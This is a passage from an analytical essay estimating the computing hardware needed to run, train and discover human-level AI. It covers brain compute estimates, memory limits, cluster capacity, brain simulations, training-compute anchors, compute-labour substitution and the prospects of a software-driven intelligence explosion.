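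Programs rarely reach a machine's peak speed. The TOP500 ranking is based on a benchmark of dense arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, in which LineShine reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 80% of its peak (TOP500, 2026). In a second benchmark, with sparse data that the machine must fetch from scattered places, Dongarra reports about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 1% of the first result. A human-level program that worked like the second benchmark would need about 100 times as much hardware as one that did the same amount of arithmetic but worked like the first.

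AI Impacts also counts hardware as human-level only if it costs no more than a human. It put the brain at 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and divided this by $2.6 million, the most a machine could cost under that condition, to get a threshold of 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. In 2017, cheap hardware provided 0.03 to 3 × 10¹⁰. An RTX 4090 at its launch price of $1,600 provides about 5 × 10¹⁰, and an H100 at roughly $30,000 provides about 3 × 10¹⁰. Both are more than halfway up the threshold range on a logarithmic scale, although these prices leave out the rest of the computer.

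That threshold depends on an estimate of the brain's communication, which AI Impacts converted to FLOP/s using the ratio of communication to computation in a few old supercomputers. If the brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s instead, the threshold is only 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s per dollar, and both chips exceed it about a hundredfold. The 30% chance that AI Impacts gave in 2017 would be much too low for today's hardware.

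### Memory runs out before arithmetic

A large language model shows how the limits work in practice. Mistral Large 4, whose developer publishes its parameters for anyone to run, has about 1.05 trillion of them and uses 49 billion for each token. At 50 tokens a second, its arithmetic comes to

2 × 49 billion × 50 = 4.9 × 10¹² FLOP/s,

or 6% of what the gaming card can do. By this measure, the card could run 17 copies.

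A single gaming card can't hold even one copy of the model. The model uses a different selection of parameters for each token, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory. At one byte each, they fill 1,050 GB, or the memory of 44 gaming cards. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to 22 cards, usually with some loss of quality. Four MI355X chips can hold the model at one byte per parameter, and together they have about 4,000 times the arithmetic speed that one copy needs.

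Memory speed is another limit. The machine has to read 49 GB of active parameters for each token, so generating 50 tokens a second requires reading 2.45 × 10¹² bytes a second. Even a gaming card with enough memory to hold the whole model would generate only 20 tokens a second.

A machine with too little fast memory to run a human-level system at human speed might still run it slowly. A large workstation could keep the compressed model in ordinary memory, which supplies roughly 10¹¹ bytes a second, and produce about four tokens a second, around the speed of speech. If it read the model from a solid-state drive at 10¹⁰ bytes a second, each token would take about two and a half seconds.

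### How many copies a cluster could run

Running Mistral Large 4 continuously at 50 tokens per second (one "stream") takes 4.9 × 10¹² operations per second. Colossus 2 can perform 1.1 × 10²¹ operations per second, enough for about 220 million streams, but memory limits make the number much lower.

Suppose the operator spreads each copy of the parameters over 64 H100s, so that each chip holds 16 GB. In each step, every stream on the 64 chips gains one token, and each chip reads its 16 GB once. At 50 steps a second, this uses about 0.8 × 10¹² of the 3.35 × 10¹² bytes the chip can read each second. Each stream also needs its own record of the text so far, which the chips must reread for every token. If the record takes 4 GB, each stream uses another 0.2 × 10¹² bytes a second. Each chip can then support about 12 or 13 streams, and the whole cluster about 14 million.

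At that point, the chips are using only 6% of their arithmetic capacity. If the record took 0.4 GB, the cluster could run nearly 140 million streams and would use about 62% of that capacity. Models differ widely in how compactly they store earlier text, so this design choice could change the number of copies by a factor of ten. Both results assume that the chips always read memory at full speed, which real systems don't achieve.

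These numbers are similar to devrandom's estimate that the hardware used to train a model could run millions of copies. The number of workers the streams equal depends on how many tokens the model needs to do an hour of a person's work, including its reasoning and failed attempts. Each stream produces 180,000 tokens an hour. If that is enough, 14 million streams equal 14 million people at work. If the model needs 18 million tokens, they equal 140,000 people, and if it can't do the work with any number of tokens, they equal none.

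Dividing Colossus 2's computing power by the brain estimates gives another count of the minds it could run: 110 million at 10¹³ FLOP/s each, 1.1 million at 10¹⁵, 11,000 at 10¹⁷ or one at 10²¹. ITPro reports that the large AI data centres Epoch AI tracks had a total of 15.8 million H100-equivalents in its November count, enough to run about 14 times as many minds in each case.

Copies of one mind can share its parameters, so the number of copies a cluster could run depends mainly on how fast it reads memory. Minds that learn different things may each need their own parameters, in which case the cluster's memory capacity limits how many it can hold. If each mind stores one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it needs 100 terabytes, and Colossus 2 has room for about 880 separate minds, however little arithmetic they use. At 100 gigabytes each, the limit that Byrnes preferred in 2024, it could hold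 880,000.

### The cost of long reasoning

Byrnes noted in 2023 that anyone could rent eight linked A100s, the H100's predecessor, for under $10 an hour. Together they have 640 GB of memory, enough to hold the compressed version of Mistral Large 4. Their memory is fast enough to run about ten streams at once, so each stream costs about $1 an hour if the machine is always busy, or $10 if one user has it alone.

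A task that needs a million tokens of reasoning takes one stream about five and a half hours and costs $5.60 on the shared machine or $56 on the private one. AI Impacts roughly estimates that an hour of human work costs $100, which would buy about 18 million tokens at the shared price. By that estimate, the model would be cheaper than a person at any job where it needed fewer than about 18 million tokens to do what a person does in an hour.

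Speed becomes a problem much earlier. A single stream would take about 100 hours to produce 18 million tokens. If the work divides into 100 separate attempts, 100 streams can finish it in an hour, but extra machines don't help if each step depends on the last. In that case, a model that needs more than 180,000 tokens for an hour of human work is slower than the person, even if it is much cheaper. Chips that read memory faster could shorten the wait, as could a better model that needs fewer steps.

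### From a 1982 chip to thousands of gaming cards

The lowest well-known estimate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He thought a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually get human-level AI to run on a home computer from 1995, though he didn't know whether coming close would take about a hundred years or a thousand.

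In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes says he knows of no written justification for either claim. He reports one objection to the first: real-time vision takes at least a few operations per pixel per frame. Video at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second contains about 9 million pixels a second, while early 286 processors ran at roughly 6 to 12 million cycles a second. The 286 could also address only 16 megabytes of memory. Byrnes suspects that this is too little to hold the knowledge needed for human work, and that the chip would be too slow to make up for it by working things out afresh.

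A home computer from 1995 could do around 10⁸ FLOP/s. If the brain's relevant capacity is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Yudkowsky's program would have to be about ten million times as efficient as the brain, which is close to the ratio McCarthy's claim about 1970s computers requires. Stockfish shows that such a ratio is possible for chess. For general work, the home computer's memory makes Yudkowsky's claim even harder to believe, because 16 megabytes is about a six-hundredth of Byrnes's first estimate of what a person knows. But Yudkowsky was describing what software might achieve after centuries of work, so even if he is right, the first human-level system could need a data centre.

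Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 is enough for human-level AI at human speed. He bases this on his judgement that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than the brain's tasks need, since the card provides 8.3 × 10¹³. He gives an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC sold in 2033 could run such an AI at a fifth of human speed or faster. By "human-level" he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, a much higher standard than matching a competent adult. He also assumes that programmers have had about three years to improve the program after the method became widely known.

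He lists several ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss a principle that makes the brain efficient and use far more computing instead, and that nobody will discover the principle in the following years. He ranks problems he hasn't thought of second. His argument about memory might also be confused, in which case the system would need about 10 to 100 terabytes. Or researchers might find a needlessly complicated method in which only a small part is useful, although he expects somebody to remove the rest within three years. He lowered his probabilities a little after hearing Cannell's objections about memory.

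Memory is the weakest part of Byrnes's case for this gaming card. His revised limit for a person's knowledge, 100 GB, is four times what the card holds, yet he kept his forecasts. That is consistent if most memories are dormant at any moment, as he suggests, because the PC could keep them in ordinary memory and send the card whatever it needed. The connection typically carries about 30 GB a second, so moving 1 GB would take about a thirtieth of a second. This would fail if thinking draws on most of a person's knowledge many times a second. A single MI355X, a modern data-centre chip, could hold all 100 GB, so Byrnes's reasoning supports running the system on one of those better than it supports running it on one gaming card.

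When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was that a human-level system would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. That is about the combined speed of 3,600 RTX 4090s or 300 H100s. Byrnes thought the forecast too high by a factor of at least 3,000. He speculated that the forecasters had seen that existing models were not human-level and assumed that only larger ones would be, without allowing for better methods.

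He also suggested how both estimates could be right. The Metaculus question sets a much lower standard than a von Neumann, and he thought a much bigger language model with a few additions might meet it by brute force. He was quite confident that a von Neumann would require important new ideas, which might also greatly reduce the computing power the program needs. A more capable system that came later and used better methods could therefore need less hardware than the less capable one.

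Colossus 2, one of the largest machines, could run about 3,700 human-level systems even at the Metaculus median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s each. But the 300 H100s needed for one such system cost around $9 million, more than three times what AI Impacts allows for a machine that competes with a human. On this estimate, the hardware exists but is still too expensive for most jobs.

Whether a human-level system needs a cluster or only a gaming PC also determines who could run it. Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards by the time Byrnes wrote, mostly to individuals. If one card is enough, people already have the hardware at home and lack only the software, and nobody could control the technology by watching data centres. If the system needs thousands of cards, only organisations with large machines could run it. Byrnes considers it an open question whether the first human-level system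 will run on one of the largest clusters. Researchers do many more experiments on small machines than on large ones, and he finds it plausible that a startup or university group could discover a much more efficient method and develop it on its existing hardware.

### Whether chips suit a brain-like network

A chip reaches its peak FLOP/s only when it can use each number it fetches many times. Counting FLOP/s leaves this out and treats the chip's operations as interchangeable with the brain's. Byrnes quotes Cannell's estimate that the processors of 2022 could do about 1,000 low-precision operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. In the table, the number of operations per byte fetched is about 300 for an H100 and 600 for an MI355X. The brain's ratio is close to one because a synapse stores its weight where the weight is used.

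A brain-sized network might need the memory speed of 100 gaming cards, which 30 H100s or 13 MI355Xs would match. If the network also had to store one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it would need about 4,200 gaming cards, 1,250 H100s or 350 MI355Xs. The amount of memory therefore matters more than its speed for a network built like the brain.

Sparse connections are another difficulty. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours, but chips are fastest when they multiply full grids of numbers. If a programmer filled the missing connections with zeros and the grid held ten times as many entries as there are synapses, the chip would process 10¹⁵ numbers at each step. At 100 steps a second, that is about 10¹⁷ operations a second, 90% of them multiplications by zero. One gaming card could do less than a thousandth of this work, though a hundred H100s could still do the arithmetic.

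Byrnes replies that a program need not copy the brain's layout. The brain may use large groups of neurons to represent something that a computer could represent with a single number. If he's right, the objections about memory and sparse connections apply to simulated brains but not to human-level AI in general. Language models are some evidence for his view, since their developers designed them around the dense multiplication that chips do well. But he can't point to a program that does everything the brain does in this way, so the objections are still a reason to doubt that a single card is enough. They are a much weaker reason to doubt that a cluster is, since a cluster has enough memory even for a wasteful design.

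### Simulated brains

Researchers have now simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, used 18,432 of LineShine's nodes to simulate 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They divided the brain into nearly 20,000 small regions, set the number of neurons in each from scans of its grey matter, and connected the regions in proportion to the nerve fibres that another kind of scan detects between them. The neurons follow a very simple rule, adding up their inputs and firing when the total reaches a threshold.

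The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' 64-bit peak and close to LineShine's result on the sparse benchmark. Most of the effort went into moving data. A typical message between processes was only 357 bytes, while network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so Feng and colleagues combined messages travelling in the same direction. Because signals in the brain take time to arrive, the program could also send a spike early, while the processors were busy with something else, as long as it took effect at the right moment. Together with less sorting of irrelevant messages, these changes made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version with standard communication methods.

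Storing the synapses was just as hard. In a smaller test, the team cut memory use to about a fifth by not storing most of the information about individual synapses. Whenever a neuron fired, the program recreated its connections by running a random-number generator from the same starting value, or seed. This works because the model's synapses are random within statistical limits and never change. Learning would give particular synapses particular strengths, which a program couldn't recreate from a seed. LineShine has about 130 bytes of memory for each of 100 trillion synapses, so it could probably store them explicitly, but no method this simple would let a smaller machine hold a brain that had learned something.

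Simulating each neuron in more detail takes far more arithmetic. In 2025, a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku. The model had almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025). Each neuron consisted of hundreds of interacting compartments, Arkhipov told GeekWire, and one second of activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate.

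Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the mouse simulation, under 2% of what Fugaku can do. If this speed and the 32 seconds describe the same run, each simulated second took up to

7.3 × 10¹⁵ × 32 = 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

or about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each neuron. That is very close to the 2 × 10¹⁰ that Carlsmith calculated for the artificial network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cortical neuron. With 86 billion neurons, the same level of detail would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in real time, twice the nominal peak of Colossus 2. At the efficiency the team achieved on Fugaku, a machine would need a peak more than 50 times higher still.

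Some older simulations with simpler neurons were much slower. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a simulation of 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses that took 2,482 seconds per simulated second on the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor. An earlier program took 65 seconds per simulated second for a network the size of a rat's brain, with 58 million neurons.

A slow simulation measures only how much computing a particular program needs to reproduce the chosen detail. A program that does the same work in another way might need far less, as the console emulators showed, so the brain's abilities may still be within reach. Simulations also use so little of their machines' arithmetic capacity that better communication could speed them up without any new chips. Adding nodes can help too, and Feng and colleagues report that their whole-brain simulation kept 94% of the ideal gain when they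 went from 4,608 nodes to 18,432, making it almost four times as fast. Memory speed need not prevent a simple simulation from running in real time either. If 10¹⁴ spikes reached synapses each second and each required LineShine to fetch 64 bytes, the total would be 6.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second, less than 4% of what its fast memory can supply.

A brain-sized simulation also doesn't show that human-level AI is close. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought biologists knew too little to model it across the whole brain, so the network has not learned a language or a trade. They set the synapse strengths at random and illustrated the results with the firing patterns of 5,638 neurons, which differed between an epileptic and a normal version of the model. The Allen Institute likewise presents the mouse model as a way to study how seizures and other disorders spread, which doesn't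 require the model to behave like a mouse.

LineShine can therefore hold a network with as many simple neurons and synapses as a brain, but nobody knows which connections and strengths would make it think. This is consistent with software being the limit. It is also consistent with hardware being the limit, if simple neurons leave out something essential that would take a machine larger than Colossus 2 to simulate.

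### What today's models can settle

When a language model does an intellectual task, this proves that existing machines can run a program that does it, and the proof doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Failures are harder to interpret, because the model might need more time, more parameters or better training, and only some of these would require a larger machine to run it.

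Giving the same model more computing power partly tests whether hardware is the limit. If the model solves a problem after a hundred attempts and can recognise which attempt succeeded, it was short of computing power at run time, which a faster machine would supply. If it makes the same mistake every time, the problem is what it has learned. If people's main advantage is in unfamiliar tasks, as Byrnes thinks, failures of learning may matter more, and today's models could be far from human-level even on machines large enough to run a human-level system.

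Whether a system counts as human-level also depends on the standard. A system that matched a competent adult at most office work might satisfy the Metaculus forecasters but fall far short of Byrnes's standard of John von Neumann. It could also fail AI Impacts' test if running it cost more than employing the person it replaced.

If the missing ability does require a larger model, a human-level system might need 100 times as many parameters as Mistral Large 4, with the same share of them active. It would then have about 10¹⁴ parameters, which matches the low estimate for the number of synapses in the brain. Generating 50 tokens a second would take 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, half the peak of one H100, but storing the parameters at one byte each would fill the memory of about 365 MI355Xs. Colossus 2 could do enough arithmetic to run about two million streams of the model, or 130,000 if the chips again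 reached only 6% of their peak. If the system also had to write 100 times as many tokens for each piece of work, those 130,000 streams would do only as much work as 1,300 streams without the extra tokens. The gaming PC could not run a model this large, but existing data centres could.

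## The hardware needed to create the software

Colossus 2 may be large enough to run a human-level system, but developers would still have to discover a method that works and train a system with it. Human childhood gives a rough idea of how much computing the training would need. Evidence on how much the discovery would need comes mostly from the history of AI research.

### Thirty years of a brain's computing

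If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then over 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years, it does

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

In that time, a person learns at least one language, goes to school and becomes competent at a job. Epoch AI's largest published estimate of the computation used to train an AI model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as a brain would do in 500 such lifetimes. The table shows the same comparison for other estimates of the brain's speed, and how long Colossus 2 would take at its peak.

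| Brain's speed | Computing in 30 years | Lifetimes in the largest training run | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 50,000 | 9 seconds |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 500 | 15 minutes |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 | 25 hours |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 10³⁰ FLOP | 0.0005 | 29 years |

A lifetime of brain activity takes more computing than the largest training run only if the brain does more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's main range. Even if the brain does 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, Colossus 2 could match a lifetime of its computing in about 105 days. These times assume that the learning can happen in parallel. A model can read thousands of documents at once, but a system that learned by trying things in the physical world would have to wait for the results, however many chips it had.

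One explanation for the 500-fold gap is that models learn less efficiently than people. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 30 years meets about 330 million words. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens reads more than 20,000 times as many. The computers developers already own would be more than fast enough to train a model that could learn as much as a person from as few words, so on this explanation only the software is missing.

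Another explanation is that a human lifetime is the wrong comparison, because a baby doesn't start from nothing. Evolution has already shaped the brain's layout, how it learns and what it attends to. A developer who starts with random parameters may need additional computation to do some of that work.

### How much of the work evolution did

Evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome, which holds at most 0.8 gigabytes. That is far too little to set the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses individually, so a child still has to learn almost everything an adult knows. The genome has room for learning rules, a wiring plan and a set of drives. Evolution's work therefore looks more like the research that produces a training method than like the training itself, which happens during each child's life.

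A short description can still take a lot of computing to find, as the years of testing behind Stockfish show. In her 2020 report on biological anchors for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated the equivalent amount of computing for evolution. She multiplied the computing in all the nervous systems alive at one time, about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, by roughly a billion years and got about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Colossus 2 would need around three trillion years to do that much. But evolution relied on random mutations, usually took a generation to test a change, and did not select specifically for intelligence. Researchers can do better on all three counts, so the figure is a very loose upper limit.

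Cotra put only 5% of her weight on the lifetime estimate and 10% on evolution. Most of the rest, 65%, went to estimates based on how neural networks learn. They take roughly this form:

training compute = running compute × seconds of experience per example × number of examples.

The middle term depends on how long a system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Suppose the system runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 10¹³ examples. If each example lasts a second, training takes 10²⁸ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could do in 105 days. If each lasts a day, training takes nearly 10³³ FLOP, or 25,000 years on the same machine. Predicting the next word takes a moment, while judging a research plan can take months. The uncertainty about example length is larger than most of the disagreement about the brain's speed. If most of a skill can be learned from short examples, as language models suggest,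 training needs far less compute.

Cotra combined these estimates with forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency. Her median date for AI that would transform the economy was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky argued that this kind of forecast never works because an AI would use computing differently from a brain or evolution. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also thought software progress comes from new methods that a smooth trend can't capture.

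The comparison with watts is a good reason not to use the brain's computing to predict when human-level AI will arrive. It is a weaker objection to using the lifetime figure to show what is possible. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at least one learning method turns 10²⁴ FLOP of experience into a competent adult, given what the genome supplies. Developers may never find a method that good, or may find a better one, but the example shows that hardware limited to training on that scale need not rule out human-level AI.

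Byrnes, who expects human-level AI to learn much as a brain does, compares the compute needed to train a system with the compute needed to run it. A person learns while living, so training a brain takes as much compute as running it for 30 years. Training the example language model, with 100 billion active parameters, takes as much compute as running it at ten tokens a second for 95,000 years.

If the missing method has a ratio like the brain's, training would take surprisingly little compute. At Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 30 years of learning takes about 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100s could do in 12 days at peak speed. A university might be able to afford that. But 100 failed attempts of the same length would take the same machines more than three years, so the compute needed to discover the method could still decide who reaches human-level AI first.

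### The computing behind past discoveries

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing went into 36 earlier discoveries. The developers of the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used all of them in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each discovery, Barnett added up the computing used in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

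Many of the totals are small. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight graphics chips. At peak speed, an H100 could do that much arithmetic in 11 hours, and an RTX 4090 gaming card could do it in under six days. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible arithmetic, though some still needed a large machine. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading a training run over many chips, took almost no FLOP to develop, but its developers tested it on hardware with the combined peak speed of about 50 H100s.

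Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under a limit on computing. A cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have blocked about half, and so would a cap on hardware at eight H100s. Barnett concluded that such caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically. Researchers under a cap would also run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early, so some of the blocked innovations might still have been developed.

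The study also understates the compute that discovery took, because Barnett counted published successes and left out failed experiments, earlier work that the innovations built on, and later tests at a larger scale. If the transformer's inventors had used 100 times the compute they reported, the total would be 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 46 days on one H100, which is still modest for a company. The count also treats every innovation as equally valuable, so losing half of them could mean losing much more than half the benefit.

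The arithmetic used to develop an innovation has also grown, by a factor of about 2.5 a year among innovations that took a significant amount. If this trend continues, the median for those innovations will be 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware for all the innovations will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Part of this growth may reflect the hardware researchers had, since people with larger machines tend to run larger experiments.

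Experiments support Gundlach and colleagues' warning that small tests can miss the best ideas. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) divides innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of computing. The innovations that need a lot of computing include most of the advances with the greatest impact, but in the paper's tests on a small model they had no effect or made the model slightly worse.

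Small experiments have also led researchers to wrong conclusions. In 2020, OpenAI researchers calculated how developers should divide a growing budget between larger models and more data, but they recommended too little data. Gundlach and colleagues list the small size of the models tested as one reason for the error. DeepMind researchers corrected the advice in 2022 after training larger models.

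The transformer's history is more encouraging for people with small machines. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of training runs in 2017, it needed about 77 times less computing than the older LSTM. Its inventors could see on eight chips that it was better, though nobody could see how much better it would become. So people with a small machine can still find a method whose benefits grow with scale if it already has an advantage on that machine, but a method that starts out worse than its rivals is much harder to find.

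Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a deliberately extreme formula to show what dependence on scale could mean:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until T grows as well. In such a world, developers could already know the right method and still lack the hardware to benefit from it.

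They also give a reason to doubt this. Computing has grown quickly for years, so researchers have had a strong incentive to look for methods that benefit from large machines. If hardware stopped growing, researchers would look for methods that get more out of small ones. No one can tell from past discoveries how successful that search would be, because companies have never had to rely on it.

### Replacing experiments with researchers

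Whether developers need more hardware for discovery also depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. The formula that Forethought applies to research compute K and research labour L is called a CES function (for constant elasticity of substitution), and it can give the two inputs different weights:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of software progress, a is the weight on compute and ρ measures, as before, how easily one input replaces the other.

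If K stays at its present level of 1, with a at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so progress can never be more than 0.5^(−5) = 32 times as fast as today. Even a million times as much labour would make it only 24 times as fast.

The ceiling depends on both the weight a and ρ. It rises to about 410 when a is 0.3 and falls to 6 when a is 0.7. There is no ceiling when ρ is zero or positive.

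*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates directly how easily compute can replace researchers, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimizes its costs will use more compute per researcher as compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. The larger the increase for a given change in relative price, the more easily compute replaces researchers. Economists express this as an elasticity σ, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

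The paper's first estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that a company whose wages doubled relative to the price of compute would use about six times as much compute per employee. The corresponding ρ is about 0.6, so labour could replace compute without limit.

Their second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more chips, so a company can buy more chips every year without running more experiments. On this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

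The data are too weak to support one estimate over the other. Staff counts include people who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Most importantly, Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research to training spending for only one company in one year, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute at every company. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

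Even the one ratio they had is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that compute probably won't be a hard limit in the early stages. Critics took a ρ of −0.4 from studies of American manufacturing, which implies that software progress could never exceed about six times its present speed. Davidson replies that such studies usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while automated research could change it by many factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show easier substitution, perhaps because companies reorganise their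 work around whatever they have most of. The studies don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster, either.

Davidson also disputes that the number of experiments would stay fixed. If better methods halve the computing an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many. A critic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and those need more computing as the models grow. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world had enough computing to run fell over the previous decade, yet algorithms kept improving.

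That reply is weaker than it looks because companies also hired many more researchers and trained much larger models over the same decade. If some methods show their value only in large runs, part of the measured progress depended on the growth in hardware. The record is evidence that progress can continue with fewer frontier experiments relative to the world's hardware, but not that it can continue on the same hardware.

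Davidson's strongest point is that AI has many routes to improvement, and developers need only one that uses little computing. They could extrapolate from small tests, write better tools around an existing model or plan experiments more carefully. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, based partly on his intuition that a maximum speed-up below ten is implausible. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will produce gains equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute in under a year.

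### Could software improve itself on fixed hardware?

Davidson's forecast concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without any growth in hardware. If such an explosion could start now, the hardware needed to discover human-level AI may already exist.

Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so automating research does not necessarily accelerate it. Researchers describe this with a number r: each time total research effort doubles, the software's efficiency doubles r times. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers that the same chips can run. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the number of researchers then grows faster than the work needed for each further doubling, and slows down if r is below 1.

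In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. They calculate that, after full automation and with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. The first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before.

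The calculation assumes that doubling research effort more than doubles the pace of discovery. Most models assume that it less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the effort exactly doubled the pace, the same average r would produce the tenfold rise in about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so it matters more whether r is above 1 on fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates come from years when computing grew quickly, which probably makes them too high for a period when it doesn't grow. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining.

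In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating artificial researchers as interchangeable, because no number of first-year computer-science students could do the work of one outstanding researcher, and a million copies of a weak model have the same limitation. Tadepalli separates efficiency, meaning how much work AI does per unit of compute, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. Human researchers have to do the remaining tasks, which limits overall progress. With Tadepalli's values, unlimited copies of an AI that can do half the tasks would raise research output about sixfold, while unlimited copies of one that can do 90% of them would raise it about 370-fold.

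An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and each has its own version of r. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of the simulations. But the model leaves out the compute that artificial researchers need for experiments and training, and includes only what is needed to run them. The 49% is therefore a rough chance that the loop is strong enough for an explosion, assuming there is enough hardware for experiments and training.

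Cunningham and colleagues start with how AI helps its developers now. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They roughly estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

The 15% comes from multiplying three effects around the loop. The first is how much a given increase in research effort improves algorithms, which they set at 1 because both seem to have tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises as algorithms improve, which they put at 6.5. The third is how much each point of capability raises research effort. For the product of the three to exceed 1, the third must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

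Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with reports from Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably exaggerated, and labour is only one input to research, so the true gain may be smaller.

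However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is growing. Their result is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over the whole period, but weak evidence about what will happen next.

One experiment they describe shows how extra AI labour can run out of improvements to find. The evaluation organisation METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human programmers also compete. Human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. This result comes from a single run on one narrow task, and better agents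 may go further. Still, it suggests that millions of copies of an AI may all find the same easy improvements.

### What companies' spending shows

AI companies act as though hardware limits them. Chan and colleagues write that leading developers are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Companies have also repeatedly complained of shortages. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked data-centre space with enough power.

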